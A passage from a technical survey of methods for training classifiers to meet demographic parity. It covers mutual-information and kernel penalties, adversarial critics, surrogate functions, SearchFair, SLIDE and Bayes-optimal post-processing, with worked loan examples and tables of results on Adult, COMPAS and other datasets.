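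Mutual information doesn't depend on how the developer codes the groups, but it has the same weakness if the developer applies it to the sampled label. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, estimate it from a minibatch, the small set of records that a network processes in one training step. They replace the joint probability of group s and class y by

P̃(s,y) = (1/B) Σ 1[S_i = s] P(y | x_i),

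where B is the number of records and P(y | x_i) is the classifier's probability of class y for person i. They then put P̃ into the usual formula. This works for any number of groups and classes. With two classes it is the prejudice remover's penalty again, so zero guarantees only equal averages. The same is true of any other measure applied to the sampled label.

To achieve strong parity, a developer has to apply the measure to R itself. Counting no longer works, because almost no two applicants have exactly the same score.

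### Measures that compare whole distributions

Kernel methods get round this by comparing people in pairs. A Gaussian kernel gives two scores the similarity

κ(r,r′) = exp(−(r − r′)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, determines how quickly it falls.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses two tables of similarities among N people. Entry K_ij is the similarity of two people's scores, and L_ij is the similarity of their attributes, for example 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

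HSIC = (1/N²) tr(KHLH).

Multiplying by H subtracts row and column averages, and the trace, tr, then adds up the products of matching entries. The result is large if people from the same group have unusually similar scores. With kernels like these, the population value is zero only if R and S are independent. Distance covariance uses distances between people's scores and between their attributes instead of similarities, centres both tables of distances and averages the products of matching entries. It gives the same guarantee without requiring a choice of bandwidth.

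Two other measures compare the groups directly. Let a be the average similarity within one group, b the average within the other, and c the average between members of different groups. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a + b − 2c. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a version with logarithms, ln a + ln b − 2 ln c. It estimates the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between the groups' score densities f₀ and f₁:

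D_CS = −ln [ (∫f₀f₁)² / (∫f₀² ∫f₁²) ].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the ratio never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when the densities are the same.

Liu and colleagues argue that, for bell-shaped distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which mutual information is based, and they consider this an advantage. But the inequality seems to be in the wrong direction to help, because it guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small. A developer who has reduced the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence would want the reverse.

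A practical weakness of all the kernel measures is their sensitivity to the bandwidth σ. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, so that a threshold of 0.5 produces a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups' positive prediction rates. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 4 with a bandwidth of 0.01, but 0.0004 with a bandwidth of 1. When the bandwidth is wide compared with the range of the scores, the divergence is roughly the squared difference in average scores divided by σ². A value of exactly zero would still guarantee independence, but in practice the developer is back to comparing averages.

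Maximal correlation avoids the bandwidth by searching over functions:

ρ(R,S) = max Corr(f(R), g(S)),

where f and g can be any functions with finite, non-zero variance. It is zero only under independence. One possible f is "1 if the score exceeds t, otherwise 0", so a small ρ limits the parity gap at every threshold. With equal groups, the gap is never larger than ρ. The difficulty is the search, which usually requires training extra neural networks to represent f and g.

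Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, describe a relative of both maximal correlation and mutual information, the exponential Rényi mutual information:

Σ P(r,s)² / (P(r) P(s)) − 1.

The Rényi measure is also zero only under independence, and it is never smaller than ρ². It equals ρ² when there are two groups and the decisions are yes-or-no. For example, acceptance rates of 60% and 40% in groups of equal size give ρ = 0.2 and a Rényi measure of 0.04. A developer can estimate the measure by counting if the variables have few values, but continuous scores again require grouping or some other approximation.

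### Using a second network as critic

Another approach is to estimate I(R;S) with a critic, a second network that predicts a person's group from their score. If q(s|r) is the critic's predicted probability, then

I(R;S) = H(S) + E[ln q(S|R)] + E[ln (P(S|R) / q(S|R))].

The first two terms together measure how much the critic's predictions reduce uncertainty about S. The last term is the information the critic misses, and it is never negative.

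Many estimators drop the last term, which leaves a lower bound on the mutual information. Kang and colleagues point out that this is a problem when the aim is to reduce mutual information, because the classifier can lower the bound by making the critic predict poorly while the dependence remains. For example, with two equal groups, a critic that always predicts 50/50 gives an estimate of zero however strongly the scores depend on the group. Training the critic as well as possible after every step would solve this, but it is slow, and a badly initialised critic can still lead training to a poor solution.

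Kang and colleagues therefore keep the last term and estimate its probability ratio. They train the classifier so that real attributes are hard to distinguish from attributes sampled from the critic's predictions. With this term included, the overall estimate is no longer a lower bound by construction, but its accuracy depends on how well the ratio is estimated.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest the worry about critics is justified. They trained an adversarial method, in which a critic and a classifier compete, on the Adult census data with sex as S. Its parity gap averaged 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5 across runs. An ordinary network had a gap of 16.5 points and was four points more accurate.

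### Penalising internal representations

A neural network turns a person's features into successive lists of numbers, called representations, before it computes a score. A developer can use MMD or a critic, for example, to penalise dependence between S and one of these representations, V, instead of between S and the score. If V is independent of S, every classifier that uses only V meets parity, whatever it predicts and whatever threshold it applies. One team could publish V, and other teams could use it to train classifiers for new tasks without seeing S.

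If some dependence remains, the predictions share no more information with S than V does, because the data processing inequality gives I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(V;S). This limit no longer holds if a later classifier also receives the original features.

Dependence is much harder to estimate for the representation V than for the score, because the score is one number and the last hidden layer in Liu and colleagues' networks for tabular data has 64. They offer two-dimensional maps of these representations, on which the groups overlap, as evidence of fairness. This evidence is weak, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can be easy to separate in 64. When MMD's bandwidth is fixed, the network can also lower the MMD without removing the dependence. It can shrink every number in V, which makes all the pairs look similar, and the next layer can multiply the numbers back up. Mutual information doesn't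 change when V shrinks this way.

### From mutual information to the parity gap

How small does the mutual information have to be? Let q₁ and q₀ be the acceptance rates of two groups, g the gap between them, p the share of group 1 and q the overall rate. Mutual information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms, each worth about 1.44 bits), is an average over the groups:

I(Ŷ;S) = p KL(q₁‖q) + (1−p) KL(q₀‖q),

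where KL(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives KL(a‖b) ≥ 2(a−b)².

The overall rate lies between the two group rates and closer to the larger group's. Group 1 is (1−p)g away from it and group 0 is pg away. Therefore

I(Ŷ;S) ≥ 2p(1−p)²g² + 2(1−p)p²g² = 2p(1−p)g²,

and rearranging gives

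gap ≤ √( I(Ŷ;S) / (2p(1−p)) ).

By the data processing inequality, I(R;S) or I(V;S) can replace I(Ŷ;S) on the right-hand side of the bound. With I(R;S), the bound covers every threshold on the score R, and with I(V;S), it covers every later classifier that uses only V. The prejudice remover penalises I(Z;S), which would bound only the gap in average scores.

When two groups of equal size have rates of 60% and 40%, the mutual information is 0.029 bits, or 0.0201 nats. The bound is then 20.1 points, just above the actual gap of 20. The table covers cases where the group with the 40% rate is smaller.

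| Smaller group's share | Mutual information at rates of 60% and 40% | Mutual information that guarantees a gap of 5 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.029 bits | 0.0018 bits |
| 10% | 0.0105 bits | 0.00065 bits |
| 1% | 0.0012 bits | 0.00007 bits |

The same 20-point gap produces about a third as much mutual information when the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the population. A developer who sets one tolerance for mutual information therefore permits larger gaps for smaller groups. Monnier and colleagues, for example, divided the Adult data into eight groups, the smallest with about 2% of the people. Without any penalty, the mutual information was only 0.0037, yet some pairs of groups had acceptance rates more than 20 points apart.

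Xu proves a more general inequality. For any bounded function h of the prediction and any bounded function g of the attribute, the covariance of h and g, divided by the product of their largest absolute values, is at most √(2I). If h and g take the values ½ and −½, this limits the parity gap to the same 20 points for equal groups, but to about 34 points when one group is a tenth of the population. The bound derived above is tighter for the parity gap, but Xu's also covers tests that involve many classes or groups.

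Covariance shrinks with p(1−p) too. MMD, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence and the plain difference in average scores don't, because they compare the groups without weighting them by size. This is an advantage when one group is small, though a small group still makes these measures harder to estimate.

### Why the majority's rate tends to prevail

Group size also affects which group's decisions change. Lei and colleagues show that when one group makes up more than half the data, training for parity can pull everyone's predictions towards that group's pattern. They mainly analyse a constraint on acceptance rates, and find a weaker effect for mutual information and maximal correlation.

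A small example shows why. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that 40% of A and 20% of B would repay a loan. The bank can tell exactly who would repay, but it must accept the same share c of each group, somewhere between 20% and 40%. Its error rate is

0.9 × (0.4 − c) + 0.1 × (c − 0.2).

The overall error rate is lowest, at 2%, when c = 40%. The bank then makes no mistakes about A and wrongly accepts 20% of B. At c = 20%, all the mistakes would concern A, and the error rate would be 18%. Moving either group's rate by one point closes the gap by the same amount, but moving the smaller group's rate causes fewer errors. So when the groups differ in size, the common rate that causes the fewest errors is the larger group's own.

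Extra job interviews would benefit people in B, but extra loans may hurt those who default.

Lei and colleagues propose a remedy based on distributionally robust optimisation. Their method considers a range of populations whose group shares are close to those in the data, and trains the classifier for the worst case by minimising the largest penalised loss among them. They report that this reduces the pull towards the majority, both in ordinary training and when several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

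In the loan example, the remedy changes the answer only if the range includes populations in which B is the majority. If it does, and the range is symmetric, the best common rate is 30%, and the classifier makes mistakes on about 10% of each group. The groups then share the errors evenly, but the error rate in the actual population rises from 2% to 10%. That is a large increase, so the method needs a better justification than the imbalance alone.

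### The Cauchy-Schwarz and MIFair experiments

Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with other fairness methods on the Adult data, with sex as S. The table shows seven of the penalties and an ordinary network without one. The last column gives the gap among people who actually have high incomes.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap among high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
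| Difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

Mutual information produced the smallest parity gap, and Cauchy-Schwarz had the best accuracy among the penalised networks. We can't tell from a single row which is better, because a stronger or weaker penalty would change each method's accuracy and parity gap. When Liu and colleagues varied the strength, the results favoured their method, Cauchy-Schwarz, more clearly. On Adult, the gap rose abruptly at about 82% accuracy for several rival penalties, but only at about 85% for Cauchy-Schwarz.

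The ranking changed with the data. On newer census records, again with sex as S, mutual information left a gap of 0.4 points at 80.0% accuracy, and Cauchy-Schwarz left 0.8 points at 81.9%. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, Cauchy-Schwarz left the smaller gap, 1.3 points against 3.9. On celebrity photographs, where the task is to predict whether an annotator called a face attractive, Cauchy-Schwarz cut the gap between the sexes from 52 points to 1, but accuracy fell from 78% to 65%.

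Liu and colleagues trained all these networks on scores, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the reported gaps are in scores or hard decisions. In a test with a very narrow kernel, accuracy fell to 24.8%, exactly the share of high earners in the data, so the classifier had probably accepted everyone. The gap in hard decisions would then be zero, yet the reported gap was 3.4 points, which suggests that it came from scores. The ordinary network's gap suggests hard decisions instead, because at 16.5 points it is close to the 17.2 that Kamishima and colleagues measured on hard decisions, while an accurate model's average scores should differ by nearly 20 points.

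In one experiment where the scoring is clear, Liu and colleagues divided Adult into four groups by sex and race and applied a threshold of 0.5. The largest gap between any two groups was 24.1 points with Cauchy-Schwarz, 25.5 with the difference in average scores and 26.2 with HSIC. Cauchy-Schwarz was narrowly the best, but none of these classifiers is close to parity. The penalties may have been too weak, or four groups may be much harder than two. Large gaps would also be expected if the penalties mainly equalised scores.

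Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair on 45,222 Adult records, with eight groups formed from race, sex and relationship status. They too trained on the classifier's probabilities. They measured accuracy on hard decisions but didn't specify whether the Ŷ in their parity measures was also a hard decision. As the penalty grew, most gaps between pairs of groups moved towards zero, and all were within 20 points once η reached about 0.16. That standard is lenient, since acceptance rates of 60% and 40% would pass. In a test with three hair colours as classes, the strongest penalty cut mutual information by 96% and lowered accuracy by about 9%.

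They also compared MIFair with a 2020 method by Cho, Hwang and Suh, which penalises a smooth approximation of the hard decisions. The comparison used 20 groups and measured unfairness as the sum of the differences between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. An ordinary network had a sum of 1.10 and an accuracy of 84.6%. Neither method was better than the other on both unfairness and accuracy. The strongest MIFair penalty reduced the sum to 0.19 at 78.8% accuracy. Cho and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.02, but at 76.0% accuracy, little better than refusing everyone, and a stronger penalty made both figures worse.

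### Sampling error in training

A minibatch contains a limited number of people, so groups differ by chance even if the classifier satisfies parity. Mutual information can't be negative, and these chance differences therefore push its estimate upwards. Xu gives a formula for the bias in the conditional mutual information used for separation. Its counterpart for parity is approximately

(number of classes − 1) × (number of groups − 1) / (2B) nats

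when the developer counts hard decisions. With two classes, two equal groups and 100 people in the batch, the bias is 0.005 nats, the same as a real gap of about 10 points. With eight groups and 256 people it is 0.014, nearly four times the 0.0037 that Monnier and colleagues measured for their unpenalised network. They avoided the problem on Adult by using the whole training set as a single batch.

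Average scores vary less than counts of hard decisions, so a penalty on scores has a smaller bias. But the bias still grows with the variance of the scores, and training can reduce it by pushing everyone's score towards the overall average, without improving parity. The bias is also larger when groups are small. Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 on COMPAS, where only about six people in each batch would belong to the less common sex.

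Xu regards the upward bias as the safer error because it overstates the dependence. A weak critic understates it and can make a biased classifier look fair.

### Whether parity carries over to new people

Even a perfect estimate on the training data doesn't guarantee parity for new applicants. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the parity gap on training data and on new data from COMPAS, with sex as S. The gap was larger on new data both with ordinary training and with each of three fairness penalties, especially when there were few training records. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties slightly reduced this difference between training and new data, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it. A flexible network can apparently lower a penalty by fitting chance patterns in the training sample, just as it can memorise labels.

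Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, bound the expected difference between the gap in a sample of n people and the gap in the population:

expected difference ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares, and κ limits how much information, in nats, the trained model contains about the features and groups of the people in the sample. The bound applies to average scores and to hard decisions, which are scores of 0 or 1. Laakom and colleagues derive a similar bound, which also shrinks as the sample grows and is smallest when the groups are equal in size.

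For a sample of 10,000 people split into two equal groups, the bound is 2.4 points if the classifier was chosen before anyone looked at the sample, because κ = 0. If a developer uses that sample to pick the fairest of 20 existing classifiers, κ can be as large as ln 20, about 3 nats, and the bound rises to 5.4 points. If one group is a tenth of the population, these two bounds become 6.5 and 15 points. A large network may contain thousands of nats of information about its training data, in which case the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

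Zamani and colleagues explain why a model with little information about S can still have this problem. It can memorise people's features while revealing almost nothing about their groups, and its measured gap may still be due to chance in the sample. Each time a developer uses the same data to adjust the penalty or choose when to stop training, κ can grow.

They also prove a much weaker version for mutual information. For the classifier chosen in advance, with 10,000 people and two equal groups, it limits the expected error in mutual information to about 0.2 nats. Under the inequality relating mutual information to the parity gap, an error of that size is compatible with a gap of 64 points. The parity gap is therefore the better quantity to certify, although mutual information may be a convenient penalty.

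A developer who knows S for a sample of people not used in training can apply the real threshold and measure the gap in the hard decisions directly, which makes most of this machinery unnecessary. With 10,000 such people, a tenth of them in the smaller group, the standard error of the measured gap is about 1.7 percentage points at acceptance rates near 50%.

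## Acting on the decisions themselves

A developer who can measure the gap between groups in hard decisions may as well train the model to reduce it, because applicants are affected by decisions rather than scores. A bank either lends to someone or doesn't, and an applicant refused with a score of 0.2 is no worse off than one refused with a score of 0.4. The four-fifths rule likewise compares hiring rates, not scores. Score penalties are popular largely because they are smooth, which makes training easier for the developer but doesn't benefit applicants.

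Requiring independent scores can also do harm when the groups already receive favourable decisions at equal rates. In the earlier example of one group with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 already gives equal acceptance rates. A penalty on the score distributions would still pull them together, and if every score was the true probability of repayment, it would make the scores less accurate. A penalty on average scores can instead leave a gap in the decisions, which was 16 points in Kamishima and colleagues' Dutch experiment. On this view, researchers who face a hard optimisation problem should look for better methods rather than change the target.

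The argument is convincing for a single accept-or-refuse decision at a fixed threshold. It is weaker if the bank also uses the score to set an interest rate, or often moves its threshold.

### Surrogate functions

The usual way to train for equal decisions is to replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a function that has a slope. Let d be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive if the classifier accepts them and negative if it refuses. In logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5, d can be the weighted sum inside the sigmoid. The parity gap is

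(1/N₁) Σ 1[d_i > 0] − (1/N₀) Σ 1[d_i > 0],

where the first sum runs over group 1 and the second over group 0. A surrogate φ(d) takes the place of the indicator in both sums. Common choices are:

- linear, φ(d) = d
- hinge, φ(d) = max(0, 1 + d)
- sigmoid, φ(d) = σ(d)
- general sigmoid, φ(d) = σ(wd), where a larger w makes the curve steeper.

The linear surrogate is the difference between the groups' average distances. It is proportional to the covariance between d and S, so constraining it is equivalent to the covariance constraint that Zafar and colleagues introduced in 2017. For logistic regression, σ(d) is the score, so the sigmoid surrogate is the difference between the groups' average scores.

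*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies the surrogate gap, the parity gap of the hard decisions minus the value of the surrogate. Training can lower the surrogate, but nothing in the loss keeps the surrogate gap small.

Suppose each group has ten applicants. In group A, six have d = 1 and four have d = −1. In group B, two have d = 5 and eight have d = −1. The classifier accepts 60% of A and 20% of B, a parity gap of 0.40.

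| Surrogate | Average in A | Average in B | Surrogate value | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hinge | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| General sigmoid, w = 5 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

With the linear and hinge surrogates, the two people at d = 5 offset the eight refusals in their group. If one of them moved to d = 15, the linear surrogate would fall to −1, as if the classifier strongly favoured B, though no decision would change. Both functions are unbounded, so one person far from the boundary can outweigh many near it. With a sigmoid, each person can add at most 1 to the group's total.

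When Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers with the linear surrogate, 7.6% of people in the Adult census data were unusually far from the boundary, as were 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in a bank marketing dataset. Nearly all of them were on the favourable side, so their effects don't cancel out within a group.

### Steepness and the gradient

A bounded surrogate comes with a guarantee if it is steep enough. Suppose φ is within γ of the actual decision (0 or 1) for everyone. Each group's average is then within γ of its acceptance rate, so

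parity gap ≤ surrogate value + 2γ.

Yao and colleagues state a smaller bound, γ plus half the surrogate value, and Khatti and colleagues state γ plus the surrogate value. Both bounds fail when φ is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other. Then γ = 0.1 and the surrogate value is 0.8, so the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9. But the classifier accepts all of one group and none of the other, so the gap is 1.

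Raising w reduces γ, but it also flattens the curve everywhere except near the boundary. The slope of the general sigmoid is

wσ(wd)(1 − σ(wd)).

For a person at d = 1, the slope is 0.20 when w = 1, 0.03 when w = 5, and about 10⁻²⁰ when w = 50. For a person exactly on the boundary, it grows from 0.25 at w = 1 to 12.5 at w = 50. With a steep surrogate, therefore, only the few people near the boundary affect training, and if there are none, the gradient is again effectively zero. In the example above, setting w = 50 would give an almost exact parity gap, but the gradient would be too small to help reduce it.

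Yao and colleagues conclude that a moderate w is enough, because a few people with intermediate values of φ can't change the average much. In their experiments on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, the general sigmoid gave fairer decisions than the linear and hinge surrogates, and its results varied less between runs.

### Satisfied constraints and unequal decisions

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) makes the best-known criticism of surrogates, that a classifier can satisfy the relaxed constraint perfectly and still make very unequal decisions. Its clearest argument concerns the intercept, the constant a classifier adds to everyone's d. Changing the intercept changes who gets accepted but shifts both groups' average d equally, so the linear surrogate stays the same.

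For example, suppose everyone in group A has d = 1, while half of group B has d = 3 and the other half has d = −1, so both groups average 1. The classifier accepts all of A and half of B, a gap of 50 percentage points in A's favour. If it subtracts 2 from everyone's d, it accepts none of A and half of B, a gap of 50 points in B's favour. If it adds 2 instead, it accepts everyone and there is no gap. The linear surrogate is zero in all three cases.

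Lohaus and colleagues also examined a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues that places the parity gap between easily optimised upper and lower bounds. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy the constraints on both bounds unless the developer allowed a gap of more than 1.13, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1.

The problem is worse with flexible models. On 1,000 Adult records, Lohaus and colleagues trained a classifier that could draw complicated boundaries, and tightened the linear constraint step by step. With weak regularisation (little pressure to keep the model simple), tightening had no effect on the parity gap. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing d for a few selected people, which reduces accuracy only slightly and barely changes the acceptance rates.

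Their own method, SearchFair, keeps a loose surrogate but uses the real gap to decide how strongly to apply it. It minimises

prediction loss + λ × (signed surrogate) + β × (model complexity).

The surrogate keeps its sign, so increasing λ continues to shift the classifier in the same direction even after the gap has closed. At λ = 0 the classifier favours one group, and at λ = 1 it usually favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the gap in the population changes continuously with λ, so if the favoured group switches, the gap must be zero at some λ in between. SearchFair finds that λ by repeatedly halving the interval, retraining and measuring the gap in hard decisions, which locates it to within a thousandth after ten halvings.

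SearchFair achieved gaps very close to zero on all six datasets tested, and only one competing method, designed for non-convex constraints, did as well. The proof requires the training problem to have a single best solution, which rules out ordinary neural networks. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved parity did so with a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Yao and colleagues correct a loose surrogate differently, with a method called balanced surrogates. They multiply φ by a factor for one group only, chosen so that the surrogate value equals the current parity gap. In the example with ten applicants per group, the hinge averages are both 1.2. Multiplying B's average by two thirds gives 0.8, so the difference becomes 0.4, which matches the parity gap. Training then changes the applicants' scores, so the method alternates between retraining and recalculating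 the factor.

Balancing made the linear and hinge surrogates fairer, but sometimes made the sigmoid ones slightly less fair. Its effect may be limited because it corrects the surrogate's value but not the shape of its slope. Moving someone from d = 5 to d = 6 still lowers the penalty without changing any decision.

### Closer approximations

*SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces a ramp-shaped surrogate of the same name. The ramp is 0 for everyone the classifier refuses, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as d goes from 0 to a small width τ, and stays at 1 beyond that. It differs from the hard decision only for people with d between 0 and τ, so the surrogate gap can't exceed the larger of the two groups' shares in that band. Kim and colleagues prove that if τ shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow, the trained classifier's parity gap approaches the permitted level or falls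 below it, a result that doesn't hold in general for the hinge.

The slope is zero outside the band, so only people the classifier narrowly accepts influence the penalty. Someone just below the threshold has no direct effect on it, though a small change could get them accepted. Even so, gradient descent worked in the experiments, and starting from a network trained with the hinge surrogate didn't improve the results.

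Kim and colleagues trained neural networks on three datasets, adjusted the penalties so that all methods had similar accuracy, and kept the fairest of several runs. Each cell gives the parity gap in percentage points, then the accuracy.

| Data | Covariance | Linear | Hinge | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 (82.1%) | 1.6 (82.1%) | 1.3 (82.8%) | 0.7 (82.2%) |
| Bank marketing | 2.9 (90.0%) | 1.6 (89.4%) | 1.5 (90.1%) | 1.3 (90.2%) |
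| Law school | 2.0 (82.5%) | 1.4 (82.4%) | 1.3 (82.5%) | 0.8 (82.5%) |

SLIDE has the smallest gap each time, but the differences are small. The covariance and linear surrogates are proportional, so they should give nearly the same classifiers, yet their gaps on the bank data differ by 1.3 points. That is more than SLIDE's advantage over the hinge surrogate on any dataset. Picking the fairest of several runs may also have hidden some of the failures that Lohaus and colleagues describe.

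On Adult, the average of SLIDE's accuracy for people with high incomes and its accuracy for people with low incomes was 72%, while a classifier that gives everybody the same answer would score 50%. Near-parity on Adult therefore doesn't require a trivial classifier, and the trivial classifiers that Lohaus and colleagues obtained probably reflect their models and training methods.

Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, start from a statistical technique for estimating a smooth distribution from a sample. They replace each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it, and estimate a group's acceptance rate as the average area above the threshold t:

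q̂_s = (1/N_s) Σ Φ((R_i − t)/h).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the bandwidth h is the width of the bell curves. The estimate is smooth in the scores, so it works with gradient descent. Cho and colleagues penalise the differences between each group's estimated rate and the overall rate.

Φ is very close to a sigmoid, so this method amounts to applying a general sigmoid to the scores. A bandwidth of 0.1 corresponds to a steepness of about 17. They nevertheless present the method as a direct calculation of the fairness measure, without a proxy.

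Bandwidth therefore matters for the same reason that steepness does. Cho and colleagues argue that a rough choice is enough. They drew 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred on the threshold, so the true rate was 50%, and got estimates of 50.6%, 50.8% and 50.9% with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. This is an easy test because the distribution is symmetric about the threshold, so smoothing moves as much of it above the threshold as below. In the earlier example, where everyone in one group is at 0.51 and everyone in the other is at 0.49, the true gap is 100 points, but the estimate is 8 points with a bandwidth of 0.1 and 68 with 0.01.

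The method still did well on real data. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, it had the best balance of accuracy and parity on COMPAS, and on Adult it roughly matched the best rival, which took much longer to train. It is less suited to problems with more than two classes. Cho and colleagues count a class as chosen when its probability exceeds 0.5, but under an argmax rule the chosen class may have a probability of only 0.4, and the estimate then omits that decision.

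### Hard constraints

With all of these penalties, the developer must guess how strong to make them. Khatti and colleagues instead specify the result they want. They minimise the prediction loss subject to the constraint that each group's acceptance rate, as estimated by a surrogate, is at least δ times the other's. With δ = 0.8, this is the four-fifths rule, which is weaker than parity.

Their surrogates are a sigmoid and a "smoothed step", a ramp with rounded corners. They train with sequential quadratic programming. At each step, the algorithm replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves that easier problem, and moves towards its solution.

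The first experiments used both surrogates without extra steepness. The smoothed step nearly achieved the requested ratio of acceptance rates, but the sigmoid fell far short because the network's output R is already a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, σ(R − 0.5) lies between 0.38 and 0.62 for everyone. The ratio of two groups' averages therefore can't fall below 0.61, so requesting a ratio of 0.6 places no constraint on the network.

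When Khatti and colleagues multiplied the distance from the threshold by 50, both surrogates closely matched the requested ratios. With δ = 0.8, accuracy on the training data was 90.1% for the law school dataset and 81.4% for Adult, and the hard decisions met the constraint on both. Results on new data were similar. A network trained on Adult under a different fairness constraint was 84.6% accurate, but the lower group acceptance rate was 12.5 percentage points below four-fifths of the higher one. Imposing both constraints together reduced accuracy to 75.7%, about the same as refusing everybody.

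The smoothed step can also be used as a penalty instead of a constraint. On the law school data, a stronger penalty sometimes made the decisions less fair, because the training problem became harder to solve. The constrained version needed little tuning but took slightly more computation.

A steepness of 50 caused no training trouble, despite the warning from Yao and colleagues, partly because scores can be at most 0.5 from a threshold of 0.5, whereas d has no limit. Even this surrogate can be inaccurate when scores are close to the threshold. With one group at 0.51 and the other at 0.49, it would give a gap of 24 points instead of 100. But steep surrogates have worked well enough on the standard datasets that the missing gradient is no longer a good reason to settle for equal average scores. The developer should still check the actual decisions, because no fixed steepness is safe for every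 distribution.

### Choosing the decision rule after training

Post-processing avoids the gradient problem. The developer trains ordinary models with a smooth loss, then chooses a rule that turns their outputs into decisions. For parity, the developer can work out the best rule exactly.

Let f(x) be the probability that a group-blind rule accepts a person with features x, and let η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x). Accepting this person is correct with probability η(x), and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − η(x). Acceptance therefore changes the chance of a correct decision by 2η(x) − 1, and

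accuracy = P(Y = 0) + E[ f(X) (2η(X) − 1) ].

The parity gap has a similar form. By Bayes' rule, group 1's acceptance rate is E[f(X) P(S=1|X)] / P(S=1), and the same holds for group 0. Subtracting gives

gap = E[ f(X) D(X) ], where D(x) = P(S=1|x)/P(S=1) − P(S=0|x)/P(S=0).

D(x) is positive if the features x are more common in group 1, and negative if they are more common in group 0. It measures how much accepting people with those features adds to the gap.

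Now choose a number λ, which acts as a price on the gap, and maximise

E[ f(X) (2η(X) − 1 − λD(X)) ].

The best choice is to accept everyone for whom the bracket is positive, which means accepting when

2P(Y=1|x) − 1 > λ [ P(S=1|x)/P(S=1) − P(S=0|x)/P(S=0) ].

The developer then adjusts λ until the gap is zero. No other group-blind rule with a zero gap can be more accurate. For any such rule, the λ term averages to zero, so the quantity that the chosen rule maximises equals accuracy minus a constant. If many people fall exactly on the borderline, the rule may have to accept some of them at random.

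*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives rules of this form from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which characterizes the most powerful statistical tests. It also proves that the gap never increases as λ rises, so a one-dimensional search finds the right value of λ.

For example, suppose that two groups are equally large and that applicants come in four equally common types.

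| Type | P(Y=1\|x) | P(S=1\|x) | 2P(Y=1\|x) − 1 | D(x) | Ordinary rule | Rule with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | accept | refuse |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 | refuse | accept |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | refuse | refuse |

The ordinary rule accepts 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. With λ = 0.5, the bank accepts 50% of each group by refusing type 2, whose features are typical of group 1, and accepting type 3, whose features are typical of group 0.

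In the example, the parity rule also denies loans to some of the people it should help. The ordinary rule would have accepted the 15% of group 0 who belong to type 2, but the parity rule refuses them because they resemble the other group. Group 0 still gains overall, since type 3 contains 40% of its members.

S enters the rule only through P(S|x) and the groups' shares of the population. The bank therefore doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision, or to have S in its loan records. It could learn P(Y=1|x) from those records and P(S=1|x) from a survey with no loan data, if both contain the same features and describe similar populations. But without some data that link features to S, nobody can calculate D(x) or find the right λ.

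### Separate thresholds for each group

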